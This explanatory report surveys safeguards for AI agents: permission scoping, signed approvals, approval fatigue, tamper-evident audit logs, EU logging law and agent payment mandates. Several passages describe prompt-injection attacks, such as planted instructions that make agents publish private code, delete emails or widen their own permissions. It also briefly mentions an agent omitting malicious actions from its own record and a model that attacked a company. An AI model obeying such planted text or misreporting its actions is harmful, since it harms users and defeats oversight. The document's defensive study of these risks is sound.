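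Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests written by a language model. MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a task took. They also examined connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to such applications, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The permissions would let it change and delete emails, although it offered only to read them.

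Zhu and colleagues guarantee that an agent under MiniScope makes no call outside its permissions, but they didn't measure how many attacks succeed or how many tasks the agent completes. The guarantee is only as fine-grained as the permissions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that if the user has allowed the agent to send mail, MiniScope won't stop it from sending the inbox to Eve.

MiniScope also takes the agent's plan as given. A bad plan may need far too many permissions, even if they are calculated perfectly, so Zhou and Zhang would apply the limit earlier, when the agent chooses a plan. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should look for one that needs only permissions the user has granted. Formally, *A*(π) ⊆ *G*, where *A*(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs and *G* is the grant. If the grant doesn't include the user's email, the agent should ask her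 for the passport number before it asks for access to her mailbox.

On their own, agents don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that can do the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time.

### Signing one exact operation

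*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the danger of giving an agent a reusable password or key. A coding agent may hold a key to its user's GitHub account, where she stores her programs, and an attacker can get it to publish her private code by planting a line in a file. If the attacker also gets the key, the harm can continue after the agent has stopped. Yu and colleagues cite an audit of 17,022 "skills", add-on packages for agents, which found that 520 of them leaked credentials.

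In their design, the user approves a single operation and the agent never sees the key:

1. The agent makes its request in the usual way, but with a harmless label where the key would go.
2. A separate program, the custodian, stores the real key in encrypted form. It turns the request into a standard description *o* of the operation, adds a random value *r*, and sends both to the user's device.
3. The device shows her the operation. If she agrees, she confirms with a passkey, for example by touching a fingerprint reader. The device then signs the description and releases a secret that the custodian needs to decrypt the key.
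4. The custodian checks the signature, carries out the operation itself and returns only the result to the agent.

Leaving out a fixed label, the device signs

β = H(*r*, H(*o*)),

where H is a hash function. The custodian computes the same value from the operation it is about to carry out. If someone changed the approved $385 seat to a $2,150 one, the signature would fail. The custodian accepts each *r* only once, which prevents anyone from submitting the same signed approval again.

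Users would quickly tire of confirming every operation, so a grant can allow repeated use until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest this for low-risk routine tasks such as reading an inbox. A user can also approve several operations at once by signing an ordered list of them.

Yu and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who controls the agent can't obtain the key or cause an operation that the user didn't authorise. The proof also assumes that the device shows the user everything that matters about the operation. In a speed test, a call took 1.21 milliseconds instead of 0.45, excluding the seconds or minutes a person takes to answer. They didn't test how often attacks succeed or how often real agents complete their tasks. They also acknowledge that the custodian will carry out a dangerous operation if the user approves it.

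The three designs would treat the business-class order quite differently:

| Design | What it limits | What could stop the $2,150 order | What its authors measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Each call, including its details | A rule on the price, if the check receives the true price | Attack success, task success and how often updates need approval |
| MiniScope | The groups of operations that a plan needs | Nothing, if the airline offers one permission for all bookings | Size of permissions, delay and number of questions |
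| SUDP | One exact operation, or a standing grant | The user, if she notices the price before she signs | Delay |

Progent and SUDP could also work together. Progent could refuse actions the rules forbid, and SUDP could keep the card details from the agent and require a signature for any action Progent allows.

### How much protection comes from the approvals

All three designs eventually depend on a person saying yes or no. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users who get too many requests grant them without proper review. Products differ in when they ask for approval. According to Zhu and colleagues, in late 2025 Claude asked about every call to a tool the user had added, OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked only about riskier actions such as using the network, and connectors usually asked once, at the start.

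Zhu and colleagues estimated the burden of confirmation requests by simulating three months of Gmail requests with four kinds of user. MiniScope asked for confirmation on between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found rates of 10–20% for agents that use websites or screens, and 30–60% for sensitive work such as clinical tasks. A language model playing a security-conscious user had to answer about a quarter as many questions as it would have if asked about each type of operation separately.

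Fewer questions don't always mean better protection, though. The simulated user who always chose "Always allow" soon stopped getting questions because she had already granted every permission.

Progent's experiments give some idea of what the approvals themselves contribute. Shi and colleagues varied how the system handled requests for wider rules on AgentDojo:

| Who decides | Attacks that succeed |
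|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Nobody: the first set of rules stays fixed | 2.5% |
| A user who approves every request | 1.0% |
| A careful user who reviews everything | 0% |

Most of the protection was in place before the user approved anything. Approving every update worked slightly better than keeping the rules fixed, probably because updates also narrowed the rules. This is encouraging for users who are tired of checking requests, but Progent's mathematical guarantee can't explain it because it doesn't cover expansions the user has approved. The protection must have come from the language model, which seldom proposed the rules that attackers needed. Shi and colleagues tried attacks aimed at this weakness, such as planting text that told the model to allow all tools, and the attacks' success rate rose only a little. A stronger attack on the model might succeed more often, and a user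 who approves everything wouldn't stop it.

The zero in the last row depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that a careful user would refuse, for example, to add a malicious address to the list of permitted recipients. They didn't test whether real people would notice the address. Zhu and colleagues simulated their users, and Yu and colleagues leave the burden of approvals in realistic use to future work. These evaluations therefore give much stronger evidence that the software requests approval at the right moments than that people respond well.

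An example from Zhu and colleagues suggests how a user might mistakenly approve a harmful request. A user asks her agent to reply to an email about a film night, but the email contains a planted instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope asks for full access to Gmail, including sending and deleting messages. In the example, the user notices the problem and refuses. But because she has just asked for a reply, she expects a request for permission to send, and a hurried user might well read as far as "send" and agree.

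### Whether to ask about everything

An approval stops a harmful action only if the system asks about it, the user reads the question, and she recognises the harm. Roughly,

P(stopped) = P(asked) × P(read, if asked) × P(recognised, if read).

A system that asks about every call will ask about every harmful one, but the user is likely to read a smaller share of the questions properly. With invented figures, suppose a user who gets fifty questions a day reads a tenth of them properly and recognises half of the harmful actions she reads about. She then stops 5% of harmful actions. Suppose instead that the system asks about only two actions a day. It misses a fifth of the harmful ones, but she reads nine questions out of ten properly, so she stops 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 36%. If clearer questions help her recognise 80% of the harmful actions she reads about, she stops about 58%.

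The real figures could be quite different, and asking users rarely works better only if the system catches enough of the harmful actions. If it missed 95% of them instead of 20%, asking about everything would be better. South and colleagues also note that it isn't always obvious which actions need the user's approval, and that a mistake either produces too many prompts or lets a critical operation through.

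Progent uses a fairly mechanical test, requesting the user's approval only when the agent tries to do something the current rules don't allow. This happened in 6% of rule updates on AgentDojo. The test works well if the initial rules are tight. But if they allow the agent to pay anyone up to $5,000, Progent won't request approval for a $4,900 payment to a thief. A second test based on the possible damage, like the scale of checks described earlier, would catch this payment.

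Zhou and Zhang would also let one approval cover several calls that carry out the same decision. A user who has approved a ticket shouldn't have to approve the seat selection, the payment and the confirmation email separately. But the approval's conditions still apply, so if the fare rises from $385 to $460 between the first call and the last, the approval no longer covers the purchase.

### Letting software answer

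The user could also let software answer some of the questions for her. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that learns which data a person is willing to share in which circumstances. Another system, Janus, applies the user's standing rules first and refers the remaining calls to a software assistant, which can consult her. In a third approach, users write reusable rules about consequences, each specifying whether the system should allow an action, refuse it or ask.

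A predictor's overall accuracy can be misleading. If a user approves 95 of 100 requests, a predictor that always answers yes would be 95% accurate but would block none of the requests she would refuse. Two error rates are more informative: how often the predictor allows requests she would have refused, and how often it refuses requests she would have allowed. Wrongly allowing a request may send her inbox to a stranger, while wrongly refusing one usually leads to an extra question or a delay.

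In a related task, Zhu and colleagues gave language models a plan and asked them to choose the smallest set of permissions that would cover it. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, found this set in 70–83% of cases, while two open models found it in 20–34%. When the three proprietary models were wrong, they mostly granted too much, except in some longer tasks with Outlook, where they often granted too little. On average, their choices allowed 3–49% more operations than necessary, depending on the model and the kind of task.

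Newer models would probably do better at this, but MiniScope's calculation already gets it right every time by its own measure, so there is little reason to leave this question to a model.

Predicting what a user would agree to is harder, because no calculation gives the right answer. Her past choices are the obvious evidence, but they are unreliable if she was tired and approved requests without reading them. A program that learned from them would repeat those careless approvals faster than she could make them. It seems better to start with rules she wrote when she had time to think, and to use predictions only for actions she could easily reverse. The program could also predict when she would say no and ask her in those cases, since an unnecessary question would take only a few seconds to answer.

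### A question worth reading

A question such as "Allow travel-agent-42 to use book_flight?" gives the user almost no information. A better one might state the consequence and show how the order differs from the user's request: "Pay $2,150 for a business-class seat that you can't cancel? You asked for a refundable economy seat for at most $400." Zhou and Zhang add that the question should mention any less intrusive alternative, such as typing in a passport number instead of giving the agent access to their mailbox.

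The agent shouldn't write this question itself, because an attacker who controls the agent would then also control the description of the attack. The text could come from the airline's quote and the stored rules, on a screen that the agent can't alter. Yu and colleagues require the user's own device to display the operation for this reason. The display also has to be complete. If it shows the price and leaves out the cancellation terms, her signature will be valid for a ticket she misunderstood. (Whether a tired click counts as consent in law is a separate matter.)

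The business-class order breaks three of her rules, so it might be better for the system to refuse it without asking her and let the agent keep looking. Asking makes more sense when an offer only narrowly breaks a rule. Suppose that at three in the morning the agent finds a refundable economy seat for $412, just over her $400 limit. She would probably say yes, but she is asleep, and the fare may be gone by seven. If the system treats silence as refusal, she sometimes loses a good fare, but treating it as approval lets anyone who can arrange for the question to arrive at night get around the limit. She could avoid the problem by deciding in the evening, when it is easier to think about, that she would pay $420 if necessary.

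## What should a record of an agent's actions contain, and when can it be trusted?

Suppose the user raises her limit to $420 before going to bed, and her agent buys a seat for $412 at three in the morning. A month later she sees the charge and remembers only that she had said $400. The airline's log shows a valid order for $412 and her bank's log shows the payment, but neither shows which limit applied at the time or that she had changed it herself.

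### What an ordinary log leaves out

Ordinary logs record events in one system. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of an entry for a completed payment, which doesn't connect the payment to the user's request, any approval she gave, or the agents that passed the task along. Operating system logs are more detailed, but Zhang (2026) points out in *Right to History* that they list each request a program makes to the operating system and can't relate these requests to the task an agent was doing.

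The records an investigator needs depend on the complaint. If an assistant has sent its user's address to a delivery company, a log may show only that the assistant connected to the company's computer, but the user wants to know what data it sent. If a purchasing agent orders stock for weeks, managers may widen or narrow its authority several times. Someone investigating an order for 400 chairs then needs to know what the agent was allowed to buy on the day it placed the order. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore treat authorisation as changing during a task and want a record of every change.

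They also want records of both the agent's exchanges with its user, who gives instructions and approvals, and its exchanges with other systems, which receive its orders and requests. Most logs cover only the exchanges with other systems, so they contain the $2,150 order but not the $400 limit.

### Four records of one booking

The architecture has four types of audit record. An interaction record captures exchanges between people and agents, such as an instruction, an approval or a refusal. An authorisation transition record captures a change in what an agent may do, for instance when the user grants, widens or withdraws permission, or permission expires. A delegation record shows who gave authority to whom, and with what limits. An action record describes what happened at the point where the action took effect, such as the airline's booking system.

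For the flight, one record of each type might look like this. The field names are simplified from those in the draft, which are placeholders.

```
{ "event_id": "int-1", "trace_id": "trip-88",
  "time": "21:00", "type": "interaction",
  "from": "customer-7319", "to": "travel-agent-42",
  "text": "Book one refundable economy seat, $400 at most." }

{ "event_id": "auth-1", "trace_id": "trip-88", "parent_id": "int-1",
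  "time": "22:15", "type": "authorization_transition",
  "actor": "customer-7319", "trigger": "user_approval",
  "old": { "max_price_usd": 400 },
  "new": { "max_price_usd": 420 } }

{ "event_id": "del-1", "trace_id": "trip-88", "parent_id": "auth-1",
  "time": "03:02", "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": "travel-agent-42", "delegatee": "agency-agent-5",
  "limits": { "cabin": "economy", "refundable": true,
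              "max_price_usd": 420 } }

{ "event_id": "act-1", "trace_id": "trip-88", "parent_id": "del-2",
  "time": "03:04", "type": "action",
  "actor": "airline-agent-9", "on_behalf_of": "customer-7319",
  "operation": "issue_ticket",
  "result": { "cabin": "business", "refundable": false,
              "price_usd": 2150 } }
```

All four have the same "trace_id", so an auditor can collect the records of this booking from several companies. The "parent_id" identifies the record that led to this one. The ticket's parent is del-2, another delegation record, which the agency's agent made when it passed the task to the airline's agent.

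The shared identifier must be passed along with the task. Each agent could send it in a header on its web requests, or an authorisation server could put it in the access token. Developers already use a similar method, the W3C Trace Context format, to follow requests through several systems, but that format would need extra fields for who is acting, for whom and with what authority. No central system matches up the records, so the method works only if every company copies the identifier faithfully.

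The record is most likely to have a gap where an agent logs in without OAuth. Sweeney, an engineer who replied to the proposal on an IETF mailing list, asked for guidance on chains where some steps use cookies, API keys or a website's own session tokens. An agent working in its user's browser relies on such a cookie, so the purchase may leave only an ordinary log entry under her name.

### Finding the agent at fault

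An auditor investigating the $2,150 ticket can start at act-1 and follow the parent identifiers back to the user's request. At each step, they compare the limits an agent received with those it passed on, to find where the limits disappeared.

| Agent at fault | What her agent passed to the agency's | What the agency's agent passed to the airline's | What the airline's agent issued |
|---|---|---|---|
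| Her own | No limits | No limits | Business class, $2,150 |
| The agency's | Refundable economy, at most $420 | No limits | Business class, $2,150 |
| The airline's | Refundable economy, at most $420 | Refundable economy, at most $420 | Business class, $2,150 |

The record del-1 contains all her limits, so her own agent passed them on correctly. If del-2 has no price limit, the agency's agent dropped it. If del-2 has the limit, the airline's agent ignored it. Both agents may also be at fault, for example if the agency's agent drops the refund condition but keeps the price limit, and the airline's agent then exceeds that limit. The records would show both faults, but not how to divide the bill, which is a question of liability.

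The auditor can check the purchase of the cheaper seat more easily, by replaying the authorisation transitions in order up to the time of the purchase. The user's limit was $400 at 9 p.m. and $420 from 10:15 p.m., so her authorisation covered the $412 fare bought at 3 a.m. This method can also show whether an agent placed an order before or after its user withdrew permission, if the companies' clocks agree closely enough.

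Two companies' records may contradict each other. Her agent's record could show that it passed on the $420 limit, while the agency's shows that no limit arrived. The dispute is fairly simple to settle if her agent delegated with a signed token, because the agency would have to produce a token with that agent's signature that allowed a $2,150 ticket. If her agent sent the limit in an unsigned message, the auditor has only the two conflicting records as evidence.

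### Who should keep the records

Kühlewind and Birkholz assume the agent is not trustworthy, since its behaviour is what the auditor wants to examine. They therefore have each party record its own part. The user's app records her instructions and approvals, the agent records its delegations and requests, and the service records each request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reports. If a planted instruction makes an agent forward its user's inbox to Eve, the agent may leave this out of its account, but the mail service will still have a record of the message.

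They also want a separate recorder that collects the agent's records and signs them with its own key. A company can run the agent and the recorder in the same software, and many probably will because it is simpler, but then whoever controls the agent can also control its records. In another arrangement, each company keeps its own records and sends copies to the company it is dealing with over their existing connection. This requires more trust in each company than an outside recorder would. Still, once the agency and the airline have exchanged copies, neither can secretly change its own version later.

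How independent the records need to be depends on whom they have to convince. IETF's *EP Architecture* (2026), another draft without official standing, observes that a log controlled by a dishonest operator is weak evidence against that operator. It also says that a company can use ordinary logging if everything happens within one trusted system and no outsider will need proof. That exception covers a company whose agent sorts its own invoices, but not a booking agency, because customers who want refunds may need proof.

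A signature shows which key signed a record, but an intruder who has taken over the recorder can sign false records with the genuine key. Attestation, which is signed evidence about the software and environment that produced a record, makes this harder. In a strong version, a protected part of the computer's hardware signs a hash of the running software, and a separate verifier compares it with the hash of the approved version. If an intruder has replaced the recorder with an altered copy, the hashes differ. Attestation doesn't help if the approved version has a flaw. In the weakest version, a company signs a statement about its own system, which adds little for anyone who doubts the company. If attestation is missing, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest recording its absence, since an auditor may want to know the reason.

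A transparency log is an append-only register that makes it possible to detect whether someone has later altered or deleted a record. The agency submits a signed record, or just its hash, and receives a receipt. If it registered a delegation without a price limit at 03:03, it can't substitute one with a limit undetected after the user complains. But the receipt only proves that the record existed in that form when the agency registered it, so a record that was false from the start also gets a valid receipt.

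Kühlewind and Birkholz would therefore register important records before they leave the company's systems, or as soon as the network allows. Registering them early helps because at 03:03 nobody knows there will be a dispute, and the agency has little reason to lie yet.

### How a changed entry shows up

Many transparency logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the records into a single value called the root. A toy version shows how. Suppose the four records above have the hashes 12, 45, 31 and 88. To combine two numbers, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. The first pair gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, so 51. The tree looks like this:

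```
                    16                      root
              /            \
          51                  09
        /    \              /    \
      12      45          31      88
    int-1   auth-1      del-1    act-1
```

Suppose del-1 originally contained no price limit because the user's agent had dropped it. The agent's provider later adds "$420" to the record to shift the blame to the agency. This changes the record's hash from 31 to 74, the value above it from 09 to 38, and the root from 16 to 19. Anyone who kept the old root can tell that something has changed.

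The auditor can check one record without seeing all the others. To show that the original del-1 was in the log, the log's operator supplies an inclusion proof, which here is just the numbers 88 and 51. The auditor combines 31 with 88 to get 09, then 51 with 09 to get 16, which matches the root. Doubling the log adds one number to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million records has about 20 numbers.

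With this toy arithmetic, the provider could easily find a false record that produces the same root. Real logs prevent this by using a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. They also mark the hashes of records differently from the hashes of pairs, so nobody can pass off a pair as a record.

The tree offers no protection if only the log's operator keeps the root. The operator could change del-1, recompute every value above it and present 19 as the original root. An auditor who has kept the real original root, 16, can ask for a consistency proof, which shows that the operator has only added entries to the end of the old log.

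An operator might also keep two versions of the log, showing one to the user and the other to the airline. Each version would pass its own checks, and only comparing their roots would expose the deception. Where the stakes justify it, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering records with several transparency logs and checking that the logs agree. The web already uses a similar system, Certificate Transparency, to record websites' certificates, and Zhang notes that it now covers billions of them.

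### A log on the user's own computer

Zhang argues that people who run agents on their own computers have a right to a complete and verifiable record of what the agents do there. Data protection law already gives people access to information companies hold about them, and Zhang extends this idea to actions software takes on their behalf. Unlike in the booking case, there may be no provider who keeps a log.

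Zhang's program, PunkGo, stands between the agent and its permanent record. It calls itself a kernel but runs as an ordinary program. An agent submits each action, and PunkGo handles it roughly as follows:

1. It checks that the agent may do this kind of thing to this file or other target, and refuses anything the user hasn't expressly allowed.
2. It calculates a cost in "energy", a budget that limits how much each agent can do, and reserves that amount.
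3. It checks that the submission has the right form, and charges the agent.
4. It adds the action to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt with the entry's number and hash.

The user can also name actions that need approval. When the agent requests one, PunkGo records the request and waits for an answer, while the agent can continue with other work. If the user refuses, the agent still loses 20% of the reserved energy, which discourages it from making endless requests until one is approved.

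To test tamper detection, Zhang submitted five actions and then changed the third directly in the database. The changed entry no longer matched its hash, and its inclusion proof failed against the original root. In another test, a separately written verifier confirmed the proofs for all ten entries in a log. These tests are useful because they show that the software works as designed, but the results are expected of a Merkle tree.

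The overhead on a fast desktop computer was small:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Typical delay for recording that an agent read something | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Typical delay for creating, changing or running something | 1.3 milliseconds |
| Actions recorded per second | About 390 to 450 |
| Size of an inclusion proof in a log of 10,000 entries | 448 bytes |
| Time to produce that proof | 19 milliseconds |

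A millisecond hardly matters when a language model may take seconds to choose its next step. But the current version loads every stored hash each time it adds an entry, so it slows down as the log grows. Zhang tried to test it with 100,000 entries but gave up because filling the log took too long. An agent taking 1,000 actions a day would reach that number in 100 days. Zhang says loading only the necessary hashes would fix this, and other Merkle logs have grown far larger.

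Anyone with full control of the computer can stop PunkGo, edit the database and build a new tree. On a home computer, that person is usually the user. She can therefore use the log to find out what her agent did, but not to prove to an airline that she didn't edit it to get a refund. Zhang suggests periodically sending the tree's roots to an outside party, or running PunkGo inside protected hardware. PunkGo can already export signed roots, but Zhang leaves the protected hardware to future work.

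PunkGo also records what the agent reports. The agent runs commands outside PunkGo and submits hashes of their inputs and outputs. PunkGo checks that these look like hashes but not that they match any real file. Zhang proves that the log is complete, meaning that it contains every action that passes the permission and budget checks. The proof doesn't cover actions that an agent never submits, so something else has to stop the agent from acting without submitting.

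Finally, PunkGo leaves refused actions out of the permanent log. In one test, five of 20 actions were attempts to change protected system files, and PunkGo blocked all five without recording any of them. An investigator would want to know about such attempts, because they may be the earliest sign that somebody has hijacked an agent. Zhang replies that an agent can't keep probing for long because every attempt uses energy, but PunkGo as described refuses a forbidden action before reserving any energy, so these attempts seem to use none. Zhang mentions that PunkGo could log refusals as an option, and it would be better to make this the default.

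### What good records can't settle

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened. If the airline keeps no record of the order, the auditor can follow the task only as far as the agency. But if the agency holds a receipt for a delegation with a $420 limit and the airline has no record, most people would suspect the airline. A single traveller can't insist on records, but a regulator or a large customer could make them a condition of doing business.

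The architecture also cannot detect collusion among everyone involved. If her agent's provider, the agency and the airline agreed on a false story at the time of the booking, their records would match and every hash would be correct. Three separate companies are unlikely to do this over one ticket. Falsifying the records is easier if one company runs the agent, the recorder and the service, as a large shopping platform might. Keeping several records then offers much less protection than it would if separate companies kept them, and a bank or payment network outside the platform may have the only independent evidence of the price.

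An accurate record can also describe a bad decision, such as the $390 flight to the wrong city. The records show her request, the delegations and the ticket, and nobody exceeded a limit. They may not show why the agent chose that city. Interaction records can include the model's written reasoning where the model reveals it, but it may leave out what actually influenced the choice. A full transcript is more useful because it allows reruns like those Anthropic did after its model attacked a real company. But reruns need the same model, which the provider may have withdrawn by then.

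Somebody also has to read the records, and Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed one of the four break-ins. The architecture is designed for investigations after the event. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave open whether the same records could help stop an agent while it is working.

### Keeping the records private

The most complete record is also the most intrusive. It may include the user's conversations with her agent, the reasons she gave for her trip, and the emails the agent read. It may also contain information about people who never used the agent, such as the friends who wrote those emails.

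Kühlewind and Birkholz propose letting a transparency log receive only a hash of a conversation, while the conversation itself stays in a store that the user or provider controls. In a dispute, an auditor can check the conversation against the logged hash. Action records can likewise contain hashes of the data a tool returned instead of the data itself. If a record has to include the data, the recorder can encrypt it so that only a particular auditor can read it.

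A short or predictable record, such as "approved", needs a random string added before hashing, just as the traveller's birth date did. But the log still shows when each interaction took place. A series of entries at three in the morning on a lawyer's account might be informative even if nobody can read them.

An auditor seldom needs the whole conversation. As with selective disclosure, the recorder can hash each message separately, so that the user can hand over the one about the price limit and withhold the one about her job interview. But she could also withhold the message in which she raised the limit to $420, so the auditor should at least be able to see how many messages she withheld and when she sent them.

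Hash-only registration also makes deletion possible. Nobody can remove an entry from an append-only log without breaking the log, but the store can delete the conversation and its random string, leaving a hash that no longer reveals anything. If the store does this after 30 days, a user who notices a charge after 40 has lost her evidence, but if it keeps everything for ten years, an intruder or a curious employee could read ten years of her conversations. It seems reasonable to keep a conversation about a purchase for as long as she can still dispute it, and to delete ordinary searches much sooner. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave redaction and retention to later guidance.

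The shared identifier causes another privacy problem. An auditor can use it to link records from different companies, but so can the companies themselves, which is what Flanagan fears. The airline can see from the list of earlier agents who handled the request, and from the parent identifiers how the whole task was structured. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that companies already use this kind of tracing data to profile accounts.

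One remedy is to replace the list with a meaningless code whenever a task leaves a company. The airline would see only the code, and the agency would keep the key. Other remedies are to use a different identifier for each service, or to encrypt the identifier so that only an auditor can read it. All of these make an investigation harder. If only the agency can translate the code, an auditor needs the agency's help to find out whether the agency was at fault. Encrypting the identifier for an independent auditor avoids this, but somebody has to choose the auditor before anything goes wrong.

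### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

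Much of this was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending regulation that postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The logging duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

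These duties probably won't help with the $2,150 ticket. An agent that books flights isn't usually a high-risk system. The user has no logging duty either, because the Act exempts people from a deployer's obligations when they use AI for purely personal purposes, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Zhang presents PunkGo partly as a way for individuals to comply with the Act on their own computers, but this exemption means most of them won't need to.

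Even for high-risk systems, the Act specifies the purposes of the logs but not their format or fields. A recruitment agent's log could therefore meet the requirement without showing who delegated what to whom. Help Net Security also notes that a regulator may ask six months later for proof that nobody has changed the log, which ordinary logging can't provide. The Act doesn't mention Merkle trees or transparency logs, so a company would use one mainly to make its evidence more convincing.

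### The attempt to agree on a standard

An auditor can follow a task across three companies only if the companies' records are compatible. Kühlewind and Birkholz's September 2026 draft lists what still has to be defined: the format of each record type, how the shared identifier is passed along, the rules for using attestation and transparency logs, and perhaps a common way for auditors to search the records.

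In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on whether to form a working group for this, with Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft as fellow proponents. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), the request for the session, listed an expected attendance of about 100 people. It proposed building on OAuth and existing IETF work on attestation and transparency logs, with a new data model for the records. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the document's public history gives no reason.

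The IETF held a session at its San Francisco meeting, which ran from 14 to 20 November. The agenda set aside 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the proposed group's scope and charter, and allowed no presentations of particular technical solutions. Speakers were to present the needs of ordinary users, companies that set up cloud services, and people who want to audit spoken and written conversations. The agenda ended with questions to the room and next steps.

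As of early December, the IETF doesn't appear to have announced whether it will form the group. Flanagan's account of the meeting, published on 1 December, mentions the session but no decision. For now, an airline and a booking agency that want to link their records have to agree on a format between themselves.

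## How do payment systems prove what a user authorised?

The woman who paid $2,150 can dispute the charge with her bank without waiting for a common record format. In both the EU and the US, the bank generally has to show by law that she authorised it. Banks, card networks and shops have therefore spent decades working out what counts as evidence and who pays when it is missing. This is the main reason checks on an agent's authority are most developed in payments.

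Payment systems' existing checks assume a person at the checkout. A shop asks for the card number and security code, and the bank may ask the customer to confirm the payment in its app, a step called 3-D Secure. For most online payments, EU law requires the bank to tie this confirmation to the exact amount and payee, so a thief can't reuse it for a larger payment. But the confirmation doesn't cover details such as whether a ticket is refundable, and a person has to be available to give it. Birch (2026) tells merchants in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that they used to know a person had placed the order, and only had to work out who it was and whether the card belonged to that person.

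### Two mandates for one ticket

In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by agents. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported it, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. The first version had an Intent Mandate, a Cart Mandate and a Payment Mandate. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, has a Checkout Mandate for the shop and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the money. Either type can be closed, so that it authorises one finished order, or open, so that it only sets limits.

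AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, involves three roles besides the agent and the shop. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's card details. A payment processor collects the money for the shop. A "trusted surface" is the screen where the user reads and approves a mandate, and it must run on ordinary code rather than a language model. One company may play several of these roles.

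Suppose the woman is awake when her agent finds a refundable economy seat for $385:

1. The booking agency writes out the order, with the seat, terms and price, and signs it.
2. Her agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate, and puts the same hash of the signed order in both.
3. The trusted surface shows her the contents. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
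4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the agency. The agency compares the mandate with the order it signed, and has its processor collect $385.
6. The agency and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The shared hash binds her approval to the purchase. If the agency changed the seat or the price, the order would no longer match either mandate. A thief also couldn't use a stolen Payment Mandate to pay for another order.

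The Payment Mandate lists the agency, the amount and the card, but includes only a hash of the order. Her bank and the card network can therefore confirm a payment of $385 to the agency without learning where she is flying. AP2 requires fresh randomness in the agency's signature so that they can't guess the order from its hash. However, the bank can't check the cabin or the refund terms. The agency is responsible for checking them, even though it profits from the sale. If she later disputes the charge, an investigator can use the hash to match the two mandates and see what she approved and what the agency promised.

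The signature in the third step may come from her wallet or from the company that supplies the agent. In the first arrangement, her wallet signs with a credential from an outside issuer. EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind chip card standards, has drafted a format for such credentials. In the second, the agent company shows her the screen and signs with its own key. The second arrangement is simpler because she needs no credential, but each shop has to decide which agent companies to trust. It also means that if she denies having approved the purchase, the main evidence against her comes from the company whose software may have caused the problem.

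### Buying while the user is asleep

A user who wants her agent to buy a seat at three in the morning approves an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate before going to bed. Both contain her agent's public key, so no other program can use them. When the agent finds a seat, it gets a signed order from the agency selling it and signs the closed mandates itself. It then sends the open and closed mandates together, and the recipients check that the order is within her limits.

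Her open Payment Mandate might look like this, in simplified form:

```
{ "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 40000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": ["Booking Agency"] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id":
        "hash of her open Checkout Mandate" } ],
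  "cnf": "the agent's public key",
  "exp": 1796540400 }
```

The maximum is in cents, and the mandate expires at 7:00 UTC. This mandate would have blocked the $2,150 charge because the credential provider would compare 215,000 cents with the maximum of 40,000 and refuse to issue a payment token, even if an attacker had completely taken over her agent.

It wouldn't block a non-refundable seat for $390. AP2's documentation defines limits on the amount, the payee, the card, the date and a few other things, but none on refundability or cabin class. Her open Checkout Mandate can list acceptable items by their identifiers. If the agency had a separate identifier for every fare, she could approve only refundable economy fares, and the business-class seat would fail this check too. But the fare she would have liked best may not exist until after she has gone to bed, in which case she couldn't have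 listed it.

Companies can also define new kinds of limit, such as "refundable fares only". A shop that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as not met, but can instead ask her to approve the exact order. This is the safe choice, but it makes a more carefully worded mandate more likely to wake her up with a request for approval.

A looser mandate would have allowed the $2,150 charge if, for example, it permitted any purchase from the agency on her card before seven, with no maximum or with a maximum of $2,500 in case fares rose. Every signature and hash would be valid, and the $400 limit would appear only in her chat with the agent. The agent drafts the mandate from its interpretation of her request, so if it leaves out the limit, she has to notice the omission on the trusted surface.

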